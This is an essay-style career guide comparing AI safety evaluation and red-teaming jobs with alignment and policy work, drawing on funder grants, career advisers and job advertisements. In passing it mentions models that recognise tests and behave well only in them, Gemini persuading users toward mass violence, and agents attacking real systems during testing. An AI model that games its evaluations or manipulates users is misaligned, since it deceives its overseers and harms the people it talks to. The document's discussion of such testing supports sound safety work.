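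People may also still be better than AI models at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which researchers were strongly confident.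 Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, but nobody checked whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research, so the result doesn't show that human researchers have good judgement. Wentworth, who thinks most of the field has chosen the wrong problems, would see little value in a model that learned the field's preferences. The 77% also comes from pairs where people were unusually confident and rated the two proposals far apart, so agreement on an ordinary pair would be lower.

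TASTE is still a good example of the kind of evaluation that could become more valuable. Training agents to judge research proposals requires a way to measure good judgement. Two fairly simple steps, discussion and a question about confidence, produced a much more consistent measure.

This advantage may not last. Chen and colleagues want to build a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, work that makes up a large part of many evaluators' jobs now. People who mostly run existing tests and write up the scores are likely to lose this advantage first.

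The agents' success doesn't help much with Carol's problem either. If a model can recognise its tests and behave well in them, agents that train it against those tests may only make it better at passing them. Someone with a promising idea for solving that problem has the strongest reason to turn down an ordinary evaluation job, because there may be nobody else to pursue the idea.

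## How have career advisers and funders ranked evaluation work, and why do they disagree?

Neither 80,000 Hours, the field's best-known career adviser, nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably its largest philanthropic funder, has published a ranking of evaluation against alignment research or policy work. 80,000 Hours recommends METR highly but has no separate entry for evaluation in its list of careers. Coefficient Giving put a lot of money into evaluation in 2024 and has since made its largest AI safety grant to alignment research. Neither shares Alfour's view that evaluation should get no more money or attention.

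### What 80,000 Hours recommends

The 80,000 Hours website lists nine AI-focused careers, with AI governance and policy first, technical safety research second, and advocacy and grantmaking last. Evaluation could fit under either of the first two headings, since it includes technical research, such as building cyber ranges, and governance work, such as helping officials respond to the results. Coefficient Giving puts model evaluations under "technical AI governance" in one of its calls for proposals. Listing governance first therefore doesn't rank evaluation below it. The list is also just a website menu, so its order is weak evidence of what 80,000 Hours thinks matters most.

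80,000 Hours thinks technical AI safety research may be the best way to do good for people who are well suited to it. Its career review, *AI safety technical research*, lists seven main approaches, including interpretability, making models more robust, and controlling AI systems that may be unsafe. It puts evaluation under "threat modelling", which covers capability evaluations, such as METR's tests of GPT-4, and research on whether models would do harm in practice. 80,000 Hours also says it is excited about work that could lead to safety standards for AI companies, and gives METR's work as an example.

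This is encouraging for evaluators, but parts of the review are old. It estimates the field's size as of 2022 and describes hiring as of 2023, when METR had only just begun and nobody could know whether companies would act on its findings. 80,000 Hours also doesn't claim that evaluation is better than the other approaches. It warns that researchers strongly disagree about what will work, and that people will probably find somebody who thinks whatever they choose is useless. It expects personal fit to matter more than the type of role.

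80,000 Hours also lists METR under "Top-recommended organisations" on its website, and its podcast has run three episodes about METR's work or staff since June 2025. That is a strong endorsement of one evaluator, but a job-seeker can't learn much from it about a company that writes routine safety questions for a developer.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was still time to influence laws and norms before they were settled. 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that most of the very best careers now involved AI, though it didn't think everybody should switch. The change put AI jobs further ahead of jobs in fields such as global health, but didn't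 affect the order of jobs within AI.

The decision still affects evaluators because many people find work through 80,000 Hours. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) says it publishes about 5,000 vacancies a year and knows of 142 people who found a job or similar opportunity through its job board in 2024. The board now gives more prominence to organisations working on AGI. 80,000 Hours also restarted a service that suggests candidates to employers, and reports 491 searches and about 24 known placements in which its help made some difference.

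Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave broader advice in a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded that May. He thinks technical researchers are still useful, but people underestimate the need for everyone else. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations what kinds of staff they most lacked, many named operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. Todd also sees big shortages in communications and policy. He didn't name evaluation as a shortage, but he did give METR as an example of an understaffed organisation, with about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to start only one or two each quarter.

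At that rate, METR would need four to eight years to get through its list, by which time many of the projects would be pointless. Todd mentioned this as a reason to donate. It is at least as good a reason for a qualified person to apply, since METR has to hire people to turn money into finished projects. It might need a manager or recruiter rather than another researcher.

### What Coefficient Giving has paid for

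In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks to test AI agents on difficult, realistic work. Some experts thought such agents would outperform people at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement because they mostly tested short, self-contained questions. The funder wanted tests on which a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who expected a catastrophe soon.

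The funder mainly wanted benchmarks whose tasks resembled real work, whose hardest tasks would take an expert at least a few hours, and whose scores would rise gradually as models improved. One suggestion for making scores more gradual was to give partial credit, for example by recording how often a person had to step in and help. The funder gave out $25 million before closing the call in July 2024, and $2 million before closing a companion call for other research on the effects of language models. The difference is large enough to suggest that the funder preferred benchmarks, though it may simply have received better proposals for them.

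The funder preferred capability evaluations. Projects that measured a model's values or alignment, or whether it would refuse harmful requests under attack, were ineligible. Most red-teaming and many propensity evaluations therefore couldn't get money from this call, so the $25 million was not support for "evals" in general.

Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that harder benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed it. *Thoughts on these USD1M and USD500k AI safety grants* (2024) disagreed, complaining that at least two grants went to professors who were developing AI agents themselves. One grant, of $1,045,620, paid for a Princeton benchmark of how well agents do software engineering. Developers already had strong commercial reasons to measure this, so the grant probably added little to the pace of AI, but for the same reason it may not have improved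 safety much either.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety so far that year in Open Philanthropy's public database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and was on track for about $11 million in 2024. The author feared that the field would learn exactly when frightening AI systems appeared without doing anything to stop them.

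An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that $28 million was a modest underestimate because some approved grants weren't in the database yet, and that much of the evaluation money came from the one call for benchmarks. The grantmaker also thought test results could persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2024 total of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and training, which is a wider range of work than the earlier figure covered. The $25 million for benchmarks was about 15% of that total. Evaluation received a lot of money that year, but not two-thirds of the funder's AI safety spending.

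Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, judged the programme partly by who used its results. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025), he wrote that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or pandemics. This shows that the money produced something evaluators wanted, but it would be stronger evidence of impact if Berger had named a decision that one of the benchmarks changed.

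### "Not on track", and so worth more money

In early 2025 the funder issued a second call, which opened with the statement that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". The role Open Philanthropy had in mind was the one they have in frontier safety frameworks. It saw three problems:

- Benchmarks were too easy, or tested abilities too far removed from a catastrophe.
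- Researchers couldn't predict future abilities, or how much better tools and further training would improve a model's score.
- Outside evaluators had too little access, and tighter security would make access harder to get.

The call offered between $200,000 and $5 million per project for work that could help solve any of these problems. A critic of evaluation could agree with its opening line, but the funder drew the opposite conclusion, that if governments and companies were going to rely on these tests anyway, it was worth paying to improve them.

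One of the funder's complaints seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who argue that failing a test is weak evidence of what a model can't do. The funder cited an argument that a model's failure on the tests of the time was reassuring, while success didn't prove the model dangerous. These claims are compatible if the tests are easy. A model that can't answer basic laboratory questions probably can't guide someone in building a weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be far from able to do so. The funder wanted tests so hard that a high score would be convincing evidence of danger, and failing tests that hard is much less reassuring.

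Hard tests don't stay hard for long. The call cited FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as a good example. Models had scored below 2% when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 had recently reached 25%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). A grant for a benchmark may therefore pay for only a year or two of useful measurement, which is a reason to prefer grants for methods that outlast a single set of questions. The funder's second and third problems concerned such methods. For example, it was interested in ways for a developer to prove, without handing over the model, that an outsider's test had been run correctly.

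Around the same time, Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $40 million over five months for other technical work in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Its evaluation call had no stated total, so the two calls don't show which kind of work it ranked higher.

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown a lot since then. It committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. That is more than six times the cost of the whole first benchmark programme. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking.

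Evaluation may have a smaller share of a much larger budget and still have more money than before. Epoch's grant alone is nearly three times the size of the benchmark programme, but it also covers economic research and data on AI trends. The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of how much goes to evaluation.

Coefficient Giving also still wants new evaluators. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by one of its staff, lists "additional specialized third-party auditors" among dozens of proposed new projects. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, notes that finance has independent auditors and aviation has certification authorities, while AI had nothing similar until recently. The funder was mainly paying for tests in 2023, but now seems more interested in building institutions that can use them.

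The post about grantmakers comes closest to an explicit ranking of careers by a funder. Its author expects Coefficient Giving's next hires to be among the most influential people in AI safety, because a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The author also argues that without enough grantmakers, much of the money sits unused for another year. This argument is plausible, but it comes from a job advertisement.

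### Other funders and training programmes

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, chose a much narrower project. It recommends $500,000 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, to build tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office has to enforce rules on this but lacks the capacity, and the work has to be ready before an enforcement deadline. FAR.AI had found in an earlier test that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly to do this. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

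Founders Pledge could therefore point to a regulator that needed the tests and a company that had already acted on a similar test. A donor who doubts evaluation in general could still support this grant, because its value depends much less on what governments might do with the results.

The British government funds both kinds of work through UK AISI, which tests models and also supports alignment research, including a project in which economists study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The institute's managers evidently don't think testing alone will make AI safe.

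Training programmes are weaker evidence of what their organisers think is most valuable, because organisers also have to consider what people can learn in a few months. MATS, a research fellowship, trains more than 100 people a year, and Berger credits graduates of such programmes with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and research on loss of control. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* now also invites fellows to learn grantmaking, investigate grants and help start new organisations. In a programme run by Arcadia Impact, experienced software engineers build evaluations for AISI's open-source collection. This suggests that evaluation is a practical way for engineers to enter the field, but it doesn't show that they will do more good there than elsewhere.

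Evaluators' funding gaps are also a poor guide to how funders value their work. A commenter on the post about grantmakers, who sometimes makes grants for another fund, said five organisations could each make good use of an extra $10 million. Three of them, Palisade, Apollo Research and METR, test AI models. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that even a strong organisation may have a gap because it wants a wider range of donors, has only recently found a use for more money, or is waiting for somebody to review its grant. The grantmaker's last reason, and the only one that involves a judgement about the value of the work, was that the extra spending might be worthwhile but less so than the best alternative.

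### Why a grant isn't career advice

A funder with $1 billion can support alignment research, evaluation and advocacy at the same time without being good at any of them, but a person usually has to choose one. The $160 million for Resolution is good evidence that Coefficient Giving believes in Resolution's plans and its leader, Geoffrey Irving, but very weak evidence that a security specialist who excels at breaking into networks should retrain as an alignment researcher.

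Funders and career advisers can even have reason to rank the same organisation in opposite ways. Philanthropists have little reason to give money to AISI, since the British government pays for it, but that doesn't make it a bad place to work. After a big grant, an organisation that lacked money may mostly lack people, which makes it a worse choice for the next donor and a better one for a strong applicant.

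Funders may also favour evaluation because a benchmark is something they can report as a result at the end of the year, but that doesn't give applicants a reason to prefer evaluation work.

### How separate are these opinions?

The advisers, funders and evaluators know one another well. Ajeya Cotra led the 2023 call for benchmarks, which listed METR's tasks as an example of an eligible project. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, founded by Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in a footnote to the call. Cotra has since joined METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

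Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, and Geoffrey Irving, then a senior scientist at AISI, commented on drafts of the second call. Both worked for evaluators, which had an interest in a call that described evaluation as important and short of money. But Open Philanthropy needed to know what was wrong with existing tests, and few people outside such organisations could have told it. Irving later moved to alignment research with the funder's largest AI safety grant, which suggests that these relationships don't always lead to more money for evaluation.

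Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind checked 80,000 Hours' review of technical research. Coefficient Giving has been a major donor to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving also once made a grant to OpenAI that a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules don't cover these ties because the rules mostly concern money from the companies being tested.

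This means that praise for METR from 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving shouldn't be counted as two independent assessments, though it doesn't show that anybody gave dishonest advice. They may support METR in large part because they have seen its work closely, but they have probably heard its side of the argument more often than Alfour's.

### The beliefs behind the recommendations

People who agree on the facts about evaluation can still give opposite advice because they disagree about other things. The table shows how five of these disagreements tend to affect the advice.

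| Question | Answer that favours evaluation | Answer that favours other work |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Hard, but developers can fix many problems once a test reveals them | So hard that tests mostly confirm there is no solution: do basic alignment research, or campaign to stop development |
| How soon will very capable AI arrive? | In a few years: use skills you already have on the systems companies are about to use | In decades: learn more first, and consider research that pays off slowly |
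| Will binding rules come? | Yes, and regulators will need tests and auditors | No, so a dangerous result has no legal force: campaign for rules, or work on alignment |
| Do companies act on bad news? | Often enough to make testing worthwhile | Only when it costs them little: campaign, or seek influence inside a company |
| What moves governments? | Evidence, such as a model breaking into a hardened network | Direct persuasion and public pressure: go into advocacy or communications |

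An answer in one row can make another row matter less. If companies readily act on bad news, evaluators can do a lot of good without binding rules. The whole case comes down to something like this:

```
evaluation deserves a high ranking if

    tests find the important dangers in time
    AND (companies respond willingly OR governments make them)
    AND (developers can fix the problem OR somebody can stop the model)
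```

Alfour rejects the second line, and so recommends telling lawmakers about extinction. Wentworth doubts the first line because he thinks researchers avoid the problems that matter most. Apollo Research has similar doubts about whether tests can predict how future models will behave, so it now puts the study of scheming first. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also saw problems with the first line, but it believed that money could improve the tests.

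Beliefs about alignment probably cause the deepest disagreement. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that make AI more capable, and 11 replied. One imagined an alignment problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or 10 years with it. If humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and disaster, researchers have to start well before AGI arrives. On this view, a test that detects the danger a year in advance is nearly useless unless it persuades people to stop.

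Another expert in the same collection thought that safety and capability research overlap so much that the distinction often shouldn't guide decisions. This expert wanted people worried about AI to work across many areas of machine learning, because any of them might produce useful ideas about safety. Someone who agrees will worry less if a capability benchmark also helps developers, and will see less need to decide whether evaluation or alignment research is better in general.

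Beliefs about timing have less predictable effects. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), a podcast episode, Todd plans around three possibilities. AI might automate its own development within about one to four years, it might take until the 2030s, or progress might stall for lack of computing power. The sooner the important years come, the less time people have to benefit from new skills. But Todd thinks nearly everyone should still plan at least five to ten years ahead. A year of training that makes somebody 20% more productive pays for itself in about five years:

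```
cost of retraining:    1 year of work
gain in each later year: 0.2 years of work
time to break even:    1 / 0.2 = 5 years
```

A forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to rank evaluation work against alignment research, because the ranking also depends on how hard alignment is. If AI will be extremely capable in three years, a good software engineer should probably take an evaluation job now rather than spend a long time studying alignment theory. But someone who thinks alignment will take 20 years to solve can use the same forecast to argue that somebody must start on the theory today. Short timelines led Coefficient Giving to make grants faster, but its largest grant was still for alignment research.

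Beliefs about rules and politics change faster. Berger saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, and mentioned that California's governor had vetoed a bill requiring risk assessments. California then passed SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois required audits in 2026. Anyone who dismissed evaluation work in 2024 because they expected no binding rules now has reason to rate it more highly, though these rules still don't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly on a test.

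Todd accepts that METR needs more support, but also that companies probably won't pause voluntarily, so he tells people to build political support for a pause as well (Qureshi). These views are consistent because testing can lead a company to fix a flaw, which costs it far less than stopping its research. Companies have often fixed weaknesses that testers showed them, so the evidence for this is fairly good. A pause may require both evaluation and advocacy, since politicians would need a reason to believe the danger is real and somebody to persuade them to act on it.

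## Which evaluation and red-teaming jobs look most valuable, and for whom?

The most valuable jobs probably involve building tests for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, or attacking safeguards that a developer will then repair. Running existing tests is usually less valuable, and hourly contract work is probably the least valuable for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Employers use similar titles for these jobs, so applicants have to look at what they would do each week and who would act on the results.

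### Five kinds of employer

Evaluators who work for a developer have the most direct influence on its decisions. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, a 2025 job advertisement, describes engineers who build systems that run thousands of versions of a test, then help write reports that "directly inform model release decisions". The managers who read these reports make the decision, so the advertisement's claim that the engineer's code determines whether a model gets released is an exaggeration. The managers can delay the model, add safeguards, change its training, or proceed as planned.

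Anthropic didn't require experience in machine learning research or knowledge of a particular risk, so many good software engineers could have done the job. But Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide for 80,000 Hours, argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. Koehler also warns that leaving can be hard, because pay often rewards people for staying, and a government or independent evaluator may worry about an applicant who owns shares in the company.

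Steven Adler led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler*, and left in late 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" and said no lab had a solution to alignment. Neither remark was about the quality of the tests. An in-house evaluator can improve a company's decisions about a model but has little influence over whether the company races to build AGI.

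At an independent organisation, evaluators spend more of their time explaining results to outsiders. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role involves running models on tasks, checking transcripts for bugs, drawing graphs, and writing up conclusions for developers, regulators and the public. METR also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. None of these audiences has to follow METR's recommendations. METR admits that its evaluations don't yet have the scale, speed and reliability needed for a formal role in regulation. An engineer who could fix that would be much more valuable than one who only keeps the current tests running.

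METR seems to find such people hard to hire. In 2024 it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. It now offers technical staff about $286,000 to $503,000, though the jobs aren't identical. One researcher left METR in 2023 to study the inner workings of models, came back in August 2024, and has since called leaving a mistake, partly because of how much they could have done with METR's resources.

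Government evaluators have less money but better access to officials. The AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team attacks the safeguards of frontier models and reports to the developers, British officials and other governments. The developers can fix flaws and the officials can issue warnings or change policy, but the team can't order them to act. The team's job advertisement was open to both junior and senior researchers.

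*Reflections on AISI* is a first-hand account by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's research director and then its chief scientist. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Irving had joined expecting to give up technical safety research, assuming that the best of it happened inside developers, and now calls that "a bad take". Some research does need a developer's computers and unreleased models, but Irving thinks company safety teams settle on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, which leaves plenty for outsiders to try. Irving left for family reasons and was encouraging people to apply for the vacant job, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Still, the account is better evidence than an advertisement because Irving has worked both inside and outside AI developers and changed position on a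 specific point.

Research on evaluation methods has the least direct influence. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists a post at Faculty, a British AI company, for a senior scientist to develop new ways of measuring AI risk and publish the results. The main users of such work are other evaluators, who can't make a developer do anything. But a good method can improve hundreds of later tests, and few people can invent one. In *Research Stream Lead*, METR asked for research leaders with public work that used careful methods and didn't overstate its results.

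Contract red-teamers often know the least about what happens to their findings. In Mercor's remote *AI Safety Red Teamer* job, workers write prompts that make models break their rules, on subjects from fraud to biosecurity. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, can end a project early. Trajectory Labs offered $50 to $80 an hour for a two-month contract testing unreleased products, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. A worker who leaves after two months will rarely see whether anyone fixed the flaws they found.

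Red-teaming findings may not be meant to improve safety. Mercor places its *LLM Red Team Specialist* hires at a leading AI lab, where they find tasks in which models "quietly get things wrong" and turn them into harder benchmarks. Each task takes a day or two. A developer could use such a benchmark to find dangerous errors or simply to build a better product, so applicants should ask which use is intended.

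Contract work can also be unpleasant. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that people know far too little about red-teamers' working arrangements and the psychological effects of the job. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) quotes Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who described "a deep emotional toll" after spending hours pushing models to produce disturbing material. It compares red-teamers with content moderators and conflict photographers, and recommends that employers adopt protections from those professions. METR pays towards therapy, while Mercor's advertisement mentions no such support. People who test hacking or long software tasks will see much less disturbing material than people who test violent or sexual content.

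These advertisements date from 2026 unless the table gives another year. The pay figures for Apollo Research come from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, and the requirements come from Apollo's own *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025). METR (2026) published its pay to the dollar.

| Job | Pay | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tests before release (2025) | $280,000–$425,000 | Strong Python engineering |
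| OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* | $310,000–$460,000 | Technical experience relevant to AI risk; US citizenship, permanent residence or refugee status |
| METR, running and improving evaluations | $285,548–$503,116 | Software engineering and experience of carrying out research |
| Apollo Research, evaluations | £100,000–£200,000 plus equity | Experiments on scheming or similar subjects; no formal background |
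| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | £65,000–£145,000 plus pension | Research on language models, ideally published; background checks |
| METR, leading research on methods (2025) | $250,000–$450,000 | Careful public research and some other outstanding achievement |
| Mercor, contract red-teaming | $70–$84 an hour | A relevant degree and at least five years' experience |
| Mercor, placement at a lab | $60–$90 an hour | A science or engineering master's, or equivalent; a year's relevant experience |

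The placement at a lab takes about 35 hours a week and pays the equivalent of roughly $109,000 to $164,000 a year. That is a good salary in most professions but well below what developers pay their own evaluators.

AISI's highest salary is worth much less than METR's lowest, even with an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay. AISI's second-choice candidate for many jobs is therefore probably weaker, which would make a strong applicant harder to replace. Vetting shrinks the pool further, because AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which it says usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Well-qualified people who already meet that condition have a better reason to apply than they might think from the salary alone.

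### Four kinds of work

The choice of task can matter more than the choice of employer, since most of these organisations do several kinds of work.

Software is taking over much of the routine work of running evaluations. Anthropic said in a 2025 job advertisement that an analysis system had cut evaluation time from days to minutes, and Apollo wants to automate much of the process from the first idea to the analysis. Some of the remaining work is important, though. OpenAI wants its Preparedness researcher to stop old tests from "silently" getting worse. Suppose a software update breaks a tool that the model needs for a hacking test. The score falls, everyone thinks the new model is safer, and only someone who reads the transcripts will notice the mistake. Catching such errors does more for safety than producing the weekly graph. OpenAI likewise says the work of its *Data Scientist, Preparedness*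 "goes beyond 'running evals'" to improving safeguards and detecting problems early.

**New tests** are most useful for risks that people currently measure badly. AISI's alignment red team, for example, develops ways to test whether models are misaligned, and pays the same as the misuse team (AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*). Another option is to deliberately build dangerous behaviour so people can study it. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* involves creating autonomous systems that act as adversaries, training other agents to defend against them, and demonstrating the results to policymakers. It pays up to $850,000. Someone worried about advancing AI may want to ask what else Anthropic might use those systems for.

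A new test of general ability may do less good. *Measuring is not enough anymore* is a LessWrong post by someone who helped build several capability evaluations, including a task used by METR, and is now "less proud" of that work. The post mainly criticizes METR's time horizon graph. In January 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the graph as the exponential curve to bet on, and the author suspects that the graph brought more money into AI. The author concedes that governments seem to learn from it too, but thinks AI companies and investors currently get more use out of it than the public does.

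A commenter replied that the graph came out in March 2025 and so can't have caused the progress it recorded before then. That is right, but the graph may still have attracted investment afterwards. Sequoia's article shows that investors read METR's work, but not that they would have invested less without it. I find the author's practical advice more convincing than the claim of harm. The author prefers tests that imply how developers should change their models, such as tests of monitorability, which measure how easily people or software can catch a model misbehaving. METR is preparing its first large publication on monitorability, so an evaluator there who agrees with the post can act on it without leaving.

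**Attacking safeguards** has the best record of leading to repairs, and developers pay well for it. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) offered $320,000. Irving explains that the work is easier for some risks than others. Developers broadly agree about how someone might misuse AI to make a biological weapon, and they have defences in place, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. When AISI began studying loss of control, no developer had defences against it, so researchers had to invent some to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, so researchers can now attack real defences. AISI is also automating attacks, which should make ordinary jailbreaks easy to find, so people who can think of new classes of attack will probably stay useful for longer.

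People who **investigate incidents** don't have to persuade anyone that the failure could happen. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role pays $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity to study real failures and turn them into tests and training material. The person who diagnoses a failure can therefore help train it out of the next model, which outsiders usually can't do. The role doesn't require safety experience. Outside investigations, like the one into the Hugging Face attack, are rare and depend on an invitation, so they're a poor basis for a career plan. But people who already work at METR or a similar organisation should be ready to drop other projects when one comes up.

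### Skills that are hard to replace

Security experience is valuable because evaluators have to attack systems and also protect the secrets that developers share with them. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role pays $328,000 to $579,000, about 15% more than it pays the people who run its evaluations.

Salary is a poor guide to how replaceable someone is, as biology roles show. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and includes reviewing outside testers' reports and deciding how serious their findings are. Far fewer people can do this than can write good Python, yet the maximum salary is $320,000, plus equity. Biologists probably earn less because they have fewer well-paid alternatives, not because OpenAI could easily replace them.

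Experimental design and statistics are less obvious specialities, but weak tests can mislead everybody who relies on them. Apollo wants people who look for other explanations of a finding and test them. Suppose one model breaks into a network in 3 of 10 attempts and its successor does so in 6 of 10. Its ability seems to have doubled. A statistician would first ask how often two equally good models would differ by that much:

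```
successes in total: 3 + 6 = 9, in 20 attempts
if both models are equally good, the chance that one of them
gets 6 or more of the 9 successes ≈ 37%    (Fisher's exact test)
```

A gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, so the evaluators need more runs before they tell a government that the danger has doubled. Someone who regularly prevents such mistakes is hard to replace, even if others get credit for the report.

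Good general software engineers are easier to replace, but they shouldn't rule themselves out. METR also advertised for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience to keep many thousands of test environments running at once. An evaluator has only a few days with an unreleased model and will miss them if its computers are unreliable, however good its ideas are.

### When to do something else

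Alignment research is usually the better choice for someone who has a promising idea that nobody else is pursuing, or who could supervise several junior researchers. The worked example of Dana shows how the estimates can change this choice. Irving plans to back several approaches at Resolution, the new alignment organisation, because no single one is "all that likely to work". A researcher who needs regular proof of progress may be miserable doing alignment research and do better work building tests.

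Policy work suits people who understand test results but are better at drafting rules and persuading officials than at debugging experiments. It is especially worth choosing if the findings they care about are already public but nobody has to act on them. Getting a parliament to pass a legal duty to act could then help more than adding another evaluator, because it could make all the evidence more useful. AISI is a good compromise for people who can't decide between research and policy, since Irving's job there moved between the two for two years.

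Two hypothetical candidates, Ruth and Imran, each have offers from AISI's misuse red team and an alignment group. Ruth lives in London and has spent nine years breaking into company networks. She has published nothing on machine learning, but AISI counts experience red-teaming any kind of system in an applicant's favour. The alignment group would have to spend a year training her. Imran has a doctorate in machine learning and early evidence for a new way to detect when a model is concealing information. He would be a competent red-teamer, but so would the runner-up, and nobody would continue his research if he took that job. Ruth should join the red team, and Imran should join the alignment group. He should reconsider if his method fails its next two experiments.

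### Questions to ask before accepting

METR's hiring process often includes a paid trial of about two days, which gives applicants time to ask their potential colleagues questions. Applicants elsewhere may have to request a chance to do this.

1. **What decision will my results feed, and who makes it?** A good answer names a person and a date, such as the executive who approves the next release in March. If the results merely "inform leadership", ask for the last decision they changed.

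2. **Who may publish the results?** Ask to read the relevant clause before signing. At a developer, also ask which results have stayed internal and why.

3. **What happened after the last bad result?** Find out who heard about it, how long the repair took, and whether anyone ran the test again afterwards. OpenAI fixed one of CAISI's attacks within a business day, so a manager who describes six months of discussion should be able to explain the delay. A team that has never had a bad result may have tests that are too easy.

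4. **What would lead the team to stop?** A team should be able to halt a test when agents start attacking real systems, as they did at AISI. It should also be willing to retire a test that the best models always pass, and to stop working with a developer that keeps ignoring it. If nobody can describe a situation in which they would do the last of these, the developer probably knows that too.
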